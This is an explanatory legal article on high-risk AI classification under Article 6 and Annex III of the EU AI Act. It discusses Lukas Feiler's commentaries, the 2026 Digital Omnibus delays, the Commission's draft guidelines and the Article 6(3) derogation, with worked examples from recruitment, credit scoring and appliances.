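# Lukas Feiler on high-risk AI classification under Article 6 and Annex III of the EU AI Act

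## What has Feiler written on high-risk AI, and why does classification matter?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in 2026. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and most of its duties apply to one class, "high-risk AI systems". Article 6 defines that class using two lists, Annex I and Annex III. Lukas Feiler, a technology lawyer in Vienna, has co-written two commentaries on the Act, one in German and one in English.

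Feiler is a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, where he leads the AI desk in Vienna. According to the firm's profile, *Dr. Lukas Feiler*, he also teaches AI law and data protection law at the University of Vienna and the city's private Sigmund Freud University, and he worked as a software developer and system administrator before turning to law. Most of his practice is litigation over data protection, AI and online platforms. He represents technology companies, including Google, for which he acted in an EU Court of Justice case about which member state may regulate an online provider. In at least one listed case directly concerning AI, he acted for a financial services company facing a claim that it disclose the logic of its anti-money-laundering algorithm.

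### The commentaries

A legal commentary goes through a statute article by article, printing the text, explaining the terms, and giving its authors' answer where the wording leaves a question open. Lawyers in Austria and Germany use such books constantly and cite them by article and numbered paragraph. A commentary has no official status, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. A judge or regulator may adopt a commentary's reading because the reasoning is good, but may also ignore it.

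Commentaries on the Act carry more weight than usual for now, because there is little other guidance. The publisher C.H. Beck advertises Heinze (2026), *KI-Verordnung*, a rival German commentary of 1,200 pages, partly on the ground that courts have not yet been able to interpret the Act. Practitioners, for example, rely on the literature in *Ein Jahr KI-VO* (2025), where Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck, two lawyers at Cerha Hempel, use it to work out whether a single high-risk use makes a whole system high-risk. They conclude that it does, and add in a footnote that no decisions on the point exist yet.

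The German book, *KI-VO* (the German abbreviation for the AI Act), came first. Feiler wrote it with Nikolaus Forgó, a law professor at the University of Vienna, and Verlag Österreich published it in 2024. According to a notice in facultas' customer magazine, *Wissen 1 2025* (2025), the book is 656 pages long and offers clear statements on open questions.

The English book, *The EU AI Act* by Feiler, Forgó and Nebel, appeared in October 2025. Michaela Nebel joined Feiler and Forgó for this book. The table of contents from the publisher, Globe Law and Business, does not credit any article to one author alone, so the book's views are joint views and not Feiler's alone. The introduction covers high-risk systems on pages 32 to 34. The commentary on Article 6 starts on page 149, and the commentary on Article 7, which concerns changes to Annex III, starts on page 158. Annex I starts on page 435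 and Annex III on page 441. By these page numbers, the book gives nine pages to Article 6 and about twenty to Annex III, including the statutory text. That split is reasonable, since many practical disputes are likely to be about whether a given tool matches an entry in Annex III.

Neither publisher offers the pages on Article 6 for free, so anyone who hasn't bought the books can attribute to Feiler only what he has published openly or what other authors cite him for. Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck cite the German commentary twice, once for the division of high-risk systems into those classified by the product they belong to and those classified by their area of use, and once for the rule that small companies face lower maximum fines. Both points follow from the text of the Act, and neither shows how Feiler would decide a hard case.

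Wolters Kluwer published a third book, the English commentary *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, in 2024. The University of Vienna lists it under Forgó, Pehlivan and Valcke. It is easily confused with the other English book because the titles are nearly the same, Forgó's name is on both, and Feiler contributed to both. In the Wolters Kluwer volume, Feiler and Beat König wrote on Article 3, the definitions. Guillaume Couneson wrote on Articles 6 and 7, so it would be a mistake to cite those chapters as Feiler's view of high-risk classification. The chapter on definitions is indirectly relevant, because Article 3 defines "safety component" and "intended purpose", and the classification test depends on both terms.

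### A product law with risk classes

Feiler and his co-authors present the AI Act as product regulation. The English book has a chapter on this in its introduction, and the magazine notice for the German book also mentions it.

EU product law follows a fairly fixed sequence. Legislators write general requirements into a law, and European standards bodies turn them into technical standards. If a manufacturer follows an officially published standard, the product is legally presumed to comply. Before selling the product, the manufacturer checks it against the requirements or, for some products, has an independent body check it. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities can inspect the product afterwards and order a recall if something is wrong.

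The AI Act applies this scheme to AI systems, so a provider has to classify a system before it goes on the market. A "provider", the equivalent of a manufacturer in product law, is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and the employer who uses the program is the deployer.

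Deployers of high-risk systems have duties too. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs. Product safety law, on which the Act is modelled, does not normally impose duties on the user of a product, as Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck point out. A deployer who changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk also takes on all the duties of a provider.

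The overview page European Commission's *AI Act* divides AI systems into four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The ninth, covering AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.
- **High risk.** The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, systems that score exams, credit scoring that can cost someone a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.
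- **Limited risk.** Providers and deployers of chatbots and of systems that generate text, images or video mainly owe transparency, such as disclosing that content is artificial.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Spam filters and video games belong here, and the Act asks very little of the people who make or use them.

Feiler and colleagues use much the same scheme in their introduction, with plainer labels. Their third group is generative AI and certain biometric systems under special transparency rules, and their fourth is "other AI systems". They deal separately with general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many systems run, because the Act regulates those according to their capabilities. For AI systems, the intended use matters more than the technique, so a program that filters e-mail and one that filters job applications may belong to different classes even if they work in almost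 the same way.

Classification matters because a provider has far more duties if its system is "high-risk" than if it is "other". Anderl and Ciarnau (2026), in *Hochrisiko-KI in der Bonitätsbewertung, HR, Biometrie und kritischen Infrastruktur*, set out these duties article by article. The provider must run a risk management system (Article 9), control the quality of its training and test data (Article 10), write technical documentation (Article 11) and build the system so that it keeps logs (Article 12). It must also give deployers usable instructions (Article 13), make sure that people can oversee the system (Article 14), make the system accurate, robust and secure (Article 15), and have a quality management system (Article 17). For most systems listed in Annex III, the provider then carries out the conformity assessment alone; an independent body is involved mainly for biometric systems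 where the provider has no standards to rely on. After that the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and, for most Annex III systems, enters the system in an EU database. Once the system is in use, the provider has to monitor it, correct faults and report serious incidents. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger firms, the "small mid-caps".

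### When the rules start to apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk through Annex III, and on 2 August 2027 for systems that are high-risk through the product laws in Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the start to **2 December 2027** for the Annex III group and **2 August 2028** for the Annex I group, according to the text in the Official Journal.

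The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. Parliament and Council explained the delay in recital 40, saying that standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then the extended one, August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. If the duties had begun on schedule, providers who wanted the legal presumption of compliance would have had almost no standards to follow.

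The postponement covers the high-risk rules, not the whole Act. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) that the earlier prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models still apply.

Article 6 is among the postponed provisions, except for its fifth paragraph, which requires the Commission to issue guidelines. Everything that Feiler or anyone else has written about the classification test therefore interprets a rule that does not yet apply, and courts are unlikely to produce a body of rulings on it before 2028.

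A provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant start date may also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers therefore have some reason to classify their existing products now, because the classification determines whether a later redesign will bring in the full set of duties.

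### The Commission's draft guidelines and the age of the commentaries

The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on classification, which were to include practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the delay as a major reason the Digital Omnibus moved through the legislature so quickly. More than 110 European businesses had been among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

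On 19 May 2026, the European Commission finally published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), in three parts covering general principles, Annex I and Annex III. The consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission has promised to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide. The text was still a draft at the start of December.

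The guidelines will not be binding even after adoption. The general-principles part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), says so and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice. The Commission's reading therefore has the same formal standing as Feiler's, but it carries more weight in practice. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines, so that a provider who departs from them will need a well-reasoned file, and that seems right. A commentary could supply some of the reasoning, but authorities would be harder to persuade where it contradicts the guidelines.

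Both of Feiler's commentaries predate the draft guidelines and the Omnibus, and neither has a newer edition. Any start date they give for the high-risk rules is out of date. The Omnibus also added three paragraphs to Article 6, all on the product route, rewrote the definition of "safety component" and moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so the commentaries need checking against the new text on those points. It did not change the wording of Article 7, Annex III or the original paragraphs of Article 6, including the derogation in Article 6(3) that lets some listed systems out of the high-risk class, so the commentaries still address the current law on those provisions.

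## How does an AI system become high-risk?

An AI system is high-risk if it meets either of two tests in Article 6. The first concerns the product the system belongs to (Article 6(1) and Annex I), and the second concerns the use its provider intends for it (Article 6(2) and Annex III). Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck cite the 2024 commentary for this division (Article 6, marginal number 52).

The Annex I route relies on existing product safety law to identify dangerous products, while the Annex III route uses the AI Act's own list of sensitive uses in fields such as hiring, credit and policing. Only providers on the Annex III route can invoke the derogation in Article 6(3).

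### The Annex I route: AI in regulated products

Article 6(1) sets two conditions, and a system must meet both:

1. The AI system is itself a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product.
2. That law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product, a check by an independent body, before anyone may sell it or put it into service.

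Annex I lists laws, not products, so a provider has to check whether one of those laws covers its product. The same test applies whether the AI is built into the product or added later as an update, an add-on or a remote service. An AI system is itself a product if the provider sells it separately, with its own purpose, and a listed law covers it directly. For example, a program that analyzes medical scans can be a medical device without any hardware.

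Often, though, the AI is only one part of a product, and the question is whether that part is a "safety component". Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety or property.

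The European Commission gives examples of both grounds in the Annex I part of its draft guidelines. A camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone enters its work area has a safety function. A system that times the closing of lift doors may be intended only for efficiency, but it may still be a safety component because it can injure people if it malfunctions. A system that recommends music in a connected toy does not qualify on either ground.

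In the Commission's view, whether a system has a safety function depends on what the provider intends it to do, as shown in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Whether its failure would be dangerous depends on the consequences, which are judged from the system's architecture and the ways it can fail. A provider can therefore influence the finding on safety function by how it describes the system, but has much less control over the finding on dangerous failure. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, and financial loss or inconvenience alone is not enough.

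Parliament and Council added the explanation of "safety function" through the Digital Omnibus because, according to recital 7 of the regulation, the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. They also added Article 6(1a), under which a system is not a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of things like convenience, automation, performance optimisation or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), however, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. The Commission had already taken much the same position in its May draft, so the practical change is probably small.

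The rules are unclear about systems that endanger only property. Article 3(14) covers danger to property as well as to people, but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". If an energy-saving system could burst the pipes of an empty building but not hurt anyone, its provider could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes it from the definition and Article 6(1b) does not bring it back in. An authority could answer that a system that can fail this way is not "solely" about non-safety matters.

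### A boiler and a heater

A household gas boiler might have an AI system that adjusts combustion to save fuel. The boiler falls under the EU regulation on gas appliances, which is listed in Annex I and requires an independent body to examine the boiler before sale. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the AI system is still a safety component if the boiler's design means that a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, an example the European Commission uses. Such a system meets both conditions and is high-risk.

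A similar AI system might instead be part of an electric heater with a wireless connection, where a malfunction could also start a fire. The AI system would still be a safety component, but the relevant law in Annex I would be the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers products that communicate by radio. For safety, this directive allows manufacturers to assess the product themselves, without an independent body and without having to follow official standards. The heater therefore fails the second condition, and its AI system is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

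The heater's classification stays the same even if the manufacturer needs an independent body to check how it uses the radio spectrum. Under Article 6(1c), which the Omnibus also added, an assessment does not count if the law requires it solely because of risks other than health and safety. The AI Act deliberately builds on the way product law already ranks products, even where that ranking is uneven, which is why two appliances that can both set a house on fire end up in different classes.

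Some laws call for assessment by an independent body but let manufacturers do without one if they follow harmonised standards, the officially published technical standards. In the draft, the Commission still treats these products as "required" to undergo third-party assessment, though one could argue otherwise, because a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not determine the risk class. It cites recital 15 of the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, where the EU legislators took the same position on toys.

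The Omnibus supports the Commission on this point. The new Article 43(3), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that the manufacturer of a product with a high-risk AI system can still choose self-assessment, but must then also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This rule would be largely unnecessary if choosing self-assessment took the system out of the high-risk class.

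### Section A and Section B

The effect of high-risk status depends on which of Annex I's two sections lists the law that covers the product. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows eleven laws remaining in Section A and nine now in Section B.

Section A includes laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. These laws follow the CE-marking scheme, and the AI Act's requirements apply directly alongside them. Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit individual AI Act duties where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

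Section B covers cars, aviation, railways and marine equipment, among others. An AI system in a car can be high-risk under Article 6(1), but very little of the AI Act then applies to it. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes the technical rules for cars. A car maker can therefore infer much less about its duties from the "high-risk" classification than a lift maker can.

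The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the standards developed for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. They describe a forklift whose AI emergency braking fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes and leaves no record that could explain why.

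They have a point, because protection now depends on the Commission finishing on time, and it missed its deadline for the classification guidelines. But the loss is smaller than it first appears, because the general postponement means the AI Act's own duties for products would not have started before August 2028 either. Ståhl and Romani also warn that any further narrowing of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. Under the current definition, emergency braking clearly qualifies, since its purpose is to prevent collisions.

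### The Annex III route: listed uses

Annex III has eight areas, and each contains one or more specific uses. The table gives one use from each.

| Area | One of the listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising people's emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the water supply |
| Education and vocational training | Detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Filtering job applications |
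| Essential private and public services | Evaluating a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping authorities examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge research and interpret the law |

A system must match a listed use, not just belong to one of these areas. For example, the list includes pricing life or health insurance for individuals, but not pricing car or home insurance. At the border, a system that identifies people can be high-risk, while one that only verifies travel documents falls under an exception. In the Annex III part of the draft guidelines, the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, so adding a use takes a formal amendment, and an authority cannot add one just because it seems as risky as those listed.

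Human involvement does not stop a system from matching a listed use. A program that an employer buys to filter job applications matches even if a recruiter makes every final decision. How people use the output can matter later, under the derogation. The Commission also wants to stop providers from avoiding high-risk classification by splitting a system into components that look harmless. It therefore assesses AI components that work together towards a listed use as one system, including AI agents that coordinate their actions.

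Some systems may meet both tests. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is listed in Annex III and may also be a medical device. If a system meets both tests and the product law is in Section A, the provider follows the assessment procedure in that law.

### Credit scoring and fraud detection

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended to judge whether natural persons (individuals, not companies) are creditworthy or to give them a credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. For example, it covers a bank's system that turns an applicant's income and payment history into a number, which a loan officer consults before granting a mortgage. It would still cover the system if a credit agency ran it and passed the scores on to banks or landlords.

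Suppose the bank has another system that checks whether the applicant's income statement is forged. This is fraud detection, and the European Commission would leave it outside point 5(b) even if the result feeds into the credit assessment. Both systems affect whether the applicant gets the mortgage and may process the same documents, but their purposes differ, since one estimates whether the person can and will repay and the other looks for deception.

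A product that both detects fraud and scores credit is harder to classify. The Commission's test for the exception is whether fraud detection is the *main* intended use. Elsewhere in the draft guidelines, it treats a system intended to produce credit scores for access to loans or housing as high-risk regardless of any other purpose. A provider could rely on the first passage to argue that a fraud detector with a secondary scoring function is not high-risk. The second passage fits the aim of point 5(b) better, since a bad score harms an applicant just as much when the software also detects fraud. The final guidelines should settle this.

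In the Commission's view, the fraud exception does not cover anti-money-laundering systems, which are at issue in one of Feiler's listed cases. These systems usually fall outside point 5(b) anyway because they do not assess creditworthiness. They can fall within it if the provider links them to a credit assessment and also intends them for that purpose.

The Commission's draft would also exclude credit checks from point 5(b) when they are for services it considers non-essential, such as holiday loans and premium credit cards. This reading is defensible because the heading of area 5 contains the word "essential", but point 5(b) itself refers to the creditworthiness of natural persons without that limit. The draft is not binding, so a provider that relies on this exclusion takes a risk. It is safer to treat checks on companies as excluded, because point 5(b) covers only natural persons.

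### Why the provider's intended purpose decides

Almost every entry in Annex III classifies systems by what they are "intended to be used" for. Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" as the use the *provider* intends, as specified in its instructions, promotional and sales material, statements and technical documentation. Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck consider this appropriate for a law modelled on product safety, because a provider cannot take every improper use of its system into account. On this point they cite other German-language authors (Ebers and Streitbörger, and Borges), not Feiler. They conclude that a provider can generally keep its system out of the high-risk class by defining a narrow purpose, without having to expressly rule out high-risk uses.

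They do not settle whether a provider may exclude an *obvious* high-risk use without an objective reason, a question Ebers and Streitbörger had raised. For example, a company might sell software for ranking people's written profiles but forbid its use in recruitment in the terms. If the exclusion is valid, the company avoids the provider's duties even though most of its customers may be recruiters. Otherwise, it is responsible for a use it has forbidden.

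The European Commission judges an exclusion by everything the provider publishes. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the product's examples, advertising or general positioning promote that use. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. The company in the example would probably fail to exclude recruitment if its website showed ranked CVs. The Commission does not require an objective reason for an exclusion, so a provider that really does keep away from recruitment can exclude it for purely commercial reasons.

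The draft is stricter on general-purpose tools than Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck are. If a provider presents its system as suitable for all kinds of tasks and does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem the intended purpose to include them, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider of a general chatbot would then have to expressly exclude high-risk uses or meet the high-risk requirements. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose by what the provider intended, not by what it could have foreseen. On the other hand, a provider that advertises a tool for everything has little ground to object when an authority relies on that claim.

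The definition of "intended purpose" refers only to the provider. This conflicts with the view of the law firm DLA Piper (2026) that users of multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot define the intended purpose because they determine the specific use. The user's choice matters under a different rule, Article 25.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes over the provider's duties in three situations:

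- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these matters most for ordinary businesses. Suppose a provider clearly excludes recruitment as a use of its general chatbot, but an employer sets the chatbot up to rank job applicants. The employer has changed the intended purpose and now counts as the provider of a high-risk system. Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck, citing Borges, note that only the employer's own system becomes high-risk, not other customers' copies of the same chatbot.

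If the chatbot's provider had instead advertised it for any office task and excluded nothing, then on the Commission's reading recruitment would already be part of the intended purpose, and the employer would not be changing it. The chatbot's provider would have the duties of a provider, and the employer would have only those of a deployer. A business therefore has to read its supplier's terms and marketing to know which duties it has.

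When someone else becomes the provider under Article 25, the original provider normally has to help them. Under the Omnibus, this help explicitly includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. But if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, it is also freed from this duty. The employer in the example would then have to document and test another company's system, with no right under Article 25 to that company's help.

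The Act sets no threshold for changing an intended purpose. An employer that builds a permanent screening tool on top of a chatbot has surely done so. It is less clear whether a manager does so by pasting two CVs into the chatbot and asking which is better. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, in which it plans to explain when each of the three situations arises.

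## When does a system listed in Annex III escape high-risk status?

A system that matches a use in Annex III is not high-risk if it qualifies for the derogation in Article 6(3). The general test is that the system must not pose a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. One way to meet it is "by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider and deployers of a system that qualifies do not have the high-risk duties, but other laws, such as the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), still apply.

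The derogation in Article 6(3) does not apply to systems that are high-risk under the Annex I route. It opens with "by derogation from paragraph 2", and paragraph 2 concerns only Annex III. For a product-based system, as Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck put it, the examination ends once the two conditions of Article 6(1) are met. This makes some sense, because an Annex III entry describes a use, such as recruitment, and some recruitment software does trivial work. On the Annex I route, the definition of "safety component" and the requirement of an independent check have already removed most trivial cases. A system covered by both routes, such as emergency triage software that is also a medical device requiring an independent check, therefore stays high-risk whatever its provider can show under Article 6(3).

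### The four conditions

The general test applies through four conditions, here with examples from recital 53 of the Act:

- (a) The system is intended to perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates among incoming documents.
- (b) It is intended to improve the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as polishing the language of a finished text.
- (c) It is intended to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. An example is software that checks whether a teacher has departed from an earlier grading pattern.
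- (d) It is intended to perform a preparatory task for an assessment that matters to a use in Annex III, such as translating documents that an official will then assess.

The exemption depends on the task the provider intends the system to perform. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission warns that a provider can't obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to approve the output. Human involvement helps only as evidence that the task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work.

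For condition (a), the Commission distinguishes between arranging information and judging it. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is procedural, but labelling the documents in a file "useful" or "less useful" is not, because the labels affect what the official reads. Similarly, the Commission would exempt a program that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications, but one that selects the required qualifications itself is high-risk because the selection affects who can get the job.

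Condition (b) is hard to apply. The Commission says the improvement must not produce a materially different result or change anyone's rights or economic position, but it also lists systems that flag errors in finished work as acceptable. Correcting an error that such a system finds in a benefits decision may well change what the applicant receives. The two passages are consistent if an official looks at the case again before making the correction, but the draft should say so. Nannini (2025), in *From Categorical to Contextual*, an article on recommender systems, raises a different problem, that some work has no clear point of completion. For example, a lawyer may have finished a search, but the cases the software suggests will shape the next one.

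Condition (c) allows the system more influence than the other conditions do, because a comparison with past decisions may lead people to change a decision. The Commission therefore wants the system to provide information about any discrepancy it flags, and the reviewer to consider everything that went into the original assessment. The system must not derive criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new outcome.

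For condition (d), the Commission asks how close the task is to the final decision. A system can refer a benefits official to the relevant legal provisions and still meet the condition, because that is general information. If it recommends how to decide the particular application, it is no longer preparing the assessment.

### Is meeting one condition enough?

Article 6(3) can be read as exempting any system that meets one of the four conditions, or as also requiring the provider to show that the system poses no significant risk.

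The wording favours the first reading. The general test "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled", which sounds like a complete rule. Article 6(7) also supports this reading, because it requires the Commission to delete a condition if the evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection. The legislators seem to have expected that a condition might let dangerous systems through, and their remedy was to change the condition rather than add a second test in every case.

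The main argument for the second reading is that the words about significant risk would otherwise have very little effect. Recital 53 also supports this reading, since it says that systems without material influence "could include" situations where a condition is met, which is weaker than saying that meeting a condition is enough. But a recital can only help to interpret the operative text, not override it. A court may also be reluctant to exempt a system that plainly endangers someone's rights just because its task is narrow.

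In the draft, the European Commission largely adopts the first reading. Meeting one condition is enough, even if some risk remains, and the provider doesn't have to prove separately that there is none. But the Commission also wants the conditions read narrowly and in light of the rule that the system should not materially influence the decision. Under Recital 53, a system has material influence if it affects the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making. So a provider whose "preparatory" tool in fact steers decisions will probably not escape high-risk status.

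This seems the better view because it gives effect to the word "any" without making the general test redundant. The two readings should rarely produce different results anyway, because a task that steers decisions is hard to describe as narrow or preparatory.

The Commission also limits the derogation for combined systems. A component that meets one of the derogation's conditions is still high-risk if the combined system's joint outputs materially influence decisions about individuals in a use listed in Annex III. Article 6(3) doesn't contain this rule, which is easier to defend as an interpretation of what counts as one system than as an extra condition for the derogation.

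The Commission treats the four conditions as exhaustive, so a system that meets none of them stays high-risk even if it is demonstrably harmless. Nannini would give "significant risk" a larger role, with courts considering how much weight the output carries, whether its effects are reversible, how transparent the system is and how much control users keep. These are sensible factors for judging risk, but the Act empowers the Commission to add conditions when it finds harmless systems in Annex III, and it would have little need for that power if each provider could already prove harmlessness in its own way.

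The authors who cite Feiler do not make clear which reading he prefers. Alavi Kia and Maier-Herbeck rely on other authors when they discuss the derogation.

### The profiling exception

A system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions, so it is practical to check for profiling first.

The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from Article 4(4) of the GDPR, which covers any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of an individual. The GDPR's examples include analysing or predicting someone's work performance, finances, health, interests, reliability or movements. An AI system always involves automated processing, and most systems that handle applications from individuals use personal data, so disputes will mostly be about whether the system evaluates the person.

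In the European Commission's view, an evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement. Merely grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. A customs system that uses container numbers, routes and payment methods to estimate whether a shipment breaks the rules does not profile people either, because it assesses goods.

The people profiled do not have to be the people the decision is about. The Commission describes a system that looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring patterns, which condition (c) might cover, but also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This system is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. By contrast, a system that audits completed hiring decisions with anonymised data, without assessing identifiable recruiters or applicants, can use the derogation.

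Nannini argues that the definition of profiling is too broad for this purpose. Legislators wrote it for data protection, where a low threshold gives people rights over automated evaluations of any kind. In the AI Act, the same threshold decides whether a provider faces the full set of high-risk duties. Nannini compares a music service that learns a listener's taste with a program that scores creditworthiness, which both profile people but with very different consequences.

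The comparison overstates the problem, because the profiling exception only applies to systems listed in Annex III, and music recommendations are not listed. Nannini's objection is stronger for tools within the listed areas. A listed education tool that adapts to a pupil by evaluating the pupil's abilities falls under the exception, however modest and easily reversed its effect is. Nannini also fears that providers will choose opaque systems that avoid profiling over transparent personalisation. But a court could hardly solve this through the "significant risk" test, since the Act makes profiling systems high-risk "notwithstanding" that test. The court would have to interpret "evaluate" more narrowly, or the legislators would have to change the rule.

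### A recruitment tool in three versions

Suppose a company sells recruitment software, which Annex III covers, to employers who receive hundreds of applications for each vacancy.

The first version reformats CVs so that every applicant's education, employment and languages appear under the same headings, and recruiters read the results. The European Commission would probably exempt this version, because it accepts that converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories may be preparatory if the software gives them no evaluative weight. The software also does no profiling, since it rearranges personal data without evaluating the applicant. It would lose the exemption if the provider added a "competence profile" that influences who reaches the shortlist.

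The second version flags missing documents, such as a certificate the applicant forgot to attach, so that the employer can ask for them. The closest example in the draft comes from migration, where software that detects incomplete forms and starts returning them to the applicant can count as performing a narrow procedural task. The same reasoning should apply to job applications. But the software would probably go beyond a narrow procedural task if it rejected incomplete applications or hid them from recruiters, because it would then be filtering applicants.

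The third version ranks applicants by how well they fit the job. It is high-risk both because the ranking influences whom the recruiter considers, so none of the four conditions applies, and because estimating how well somebody would do a job is profiling.

If the provider sells the first and third versions as one package, the converter would be part of a system that ranks people, and the Commission would not exempt it separately. The position is less certain if the employer buys the converter and the ranking program from different companies. The draft allows an exemption for procedural functions linked to a high-risk system if they are genuinely separable and do not "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence individual cases. A converter supplies the text that the ranking program processes, so on a literal reading it could lose its exemption because of a product its provider has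 never seen. Considering whether the converter's provider intended that combination would be more consistent with the rest of the Act.

### Documentation and registration

A provider relying on the derogation makes the assessment itself and needs no one's approval. Under Article 6(4), it must document the assessment before placing the system on the market or putting it into service, and must give the documentation to national authorities on request. The European Commission expects the documentation to describe the intended purpose, identify the Annex III use the system matches, state which condition or conditions the provider relies on and why, and explain why the system does not profile people.

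The provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database under Article 49(2). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission tried to abolish this duty through the Digital Omnibus, but the duty survived with simpler content. In recital 22 of the amending regulation, the EU's legislators call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

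Under the amendment to Annex VIII, Section B, providers no longer have to list the member states where the system is available or summarise why they consider it not to be high-risk. They must still name the condition they rely on and describe the system's intended purpose. An employer can therefore look up whether its supplier relies on, say, the "preparatory task" condition, but must ask the supplier for the reasons. Dropping the summary saves providers very little work, since they must write down their reasons anyway, and it makes weak claims harder for outsiders to spot.

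The Omnibus postponed Article 6(3) but not Article 49, so the registration duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the duty arises only when a provider has used Article 6(3), so it is hard to see what a provider would have to register before December 2027.

### How an authority can overturn the assessment

Article 80 sets out the procedure for challenging a provider's assessment, and the 2025 commentary covers it from page 373. If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification based on the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, even though the guidelines are not binding.

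If the authority concludes the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and take corrective action by a deadline. The provider must correct all the affected systems it has made available in the EU, not just those in the authority's country. If the provider fails to act, the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn from the market or recalled.

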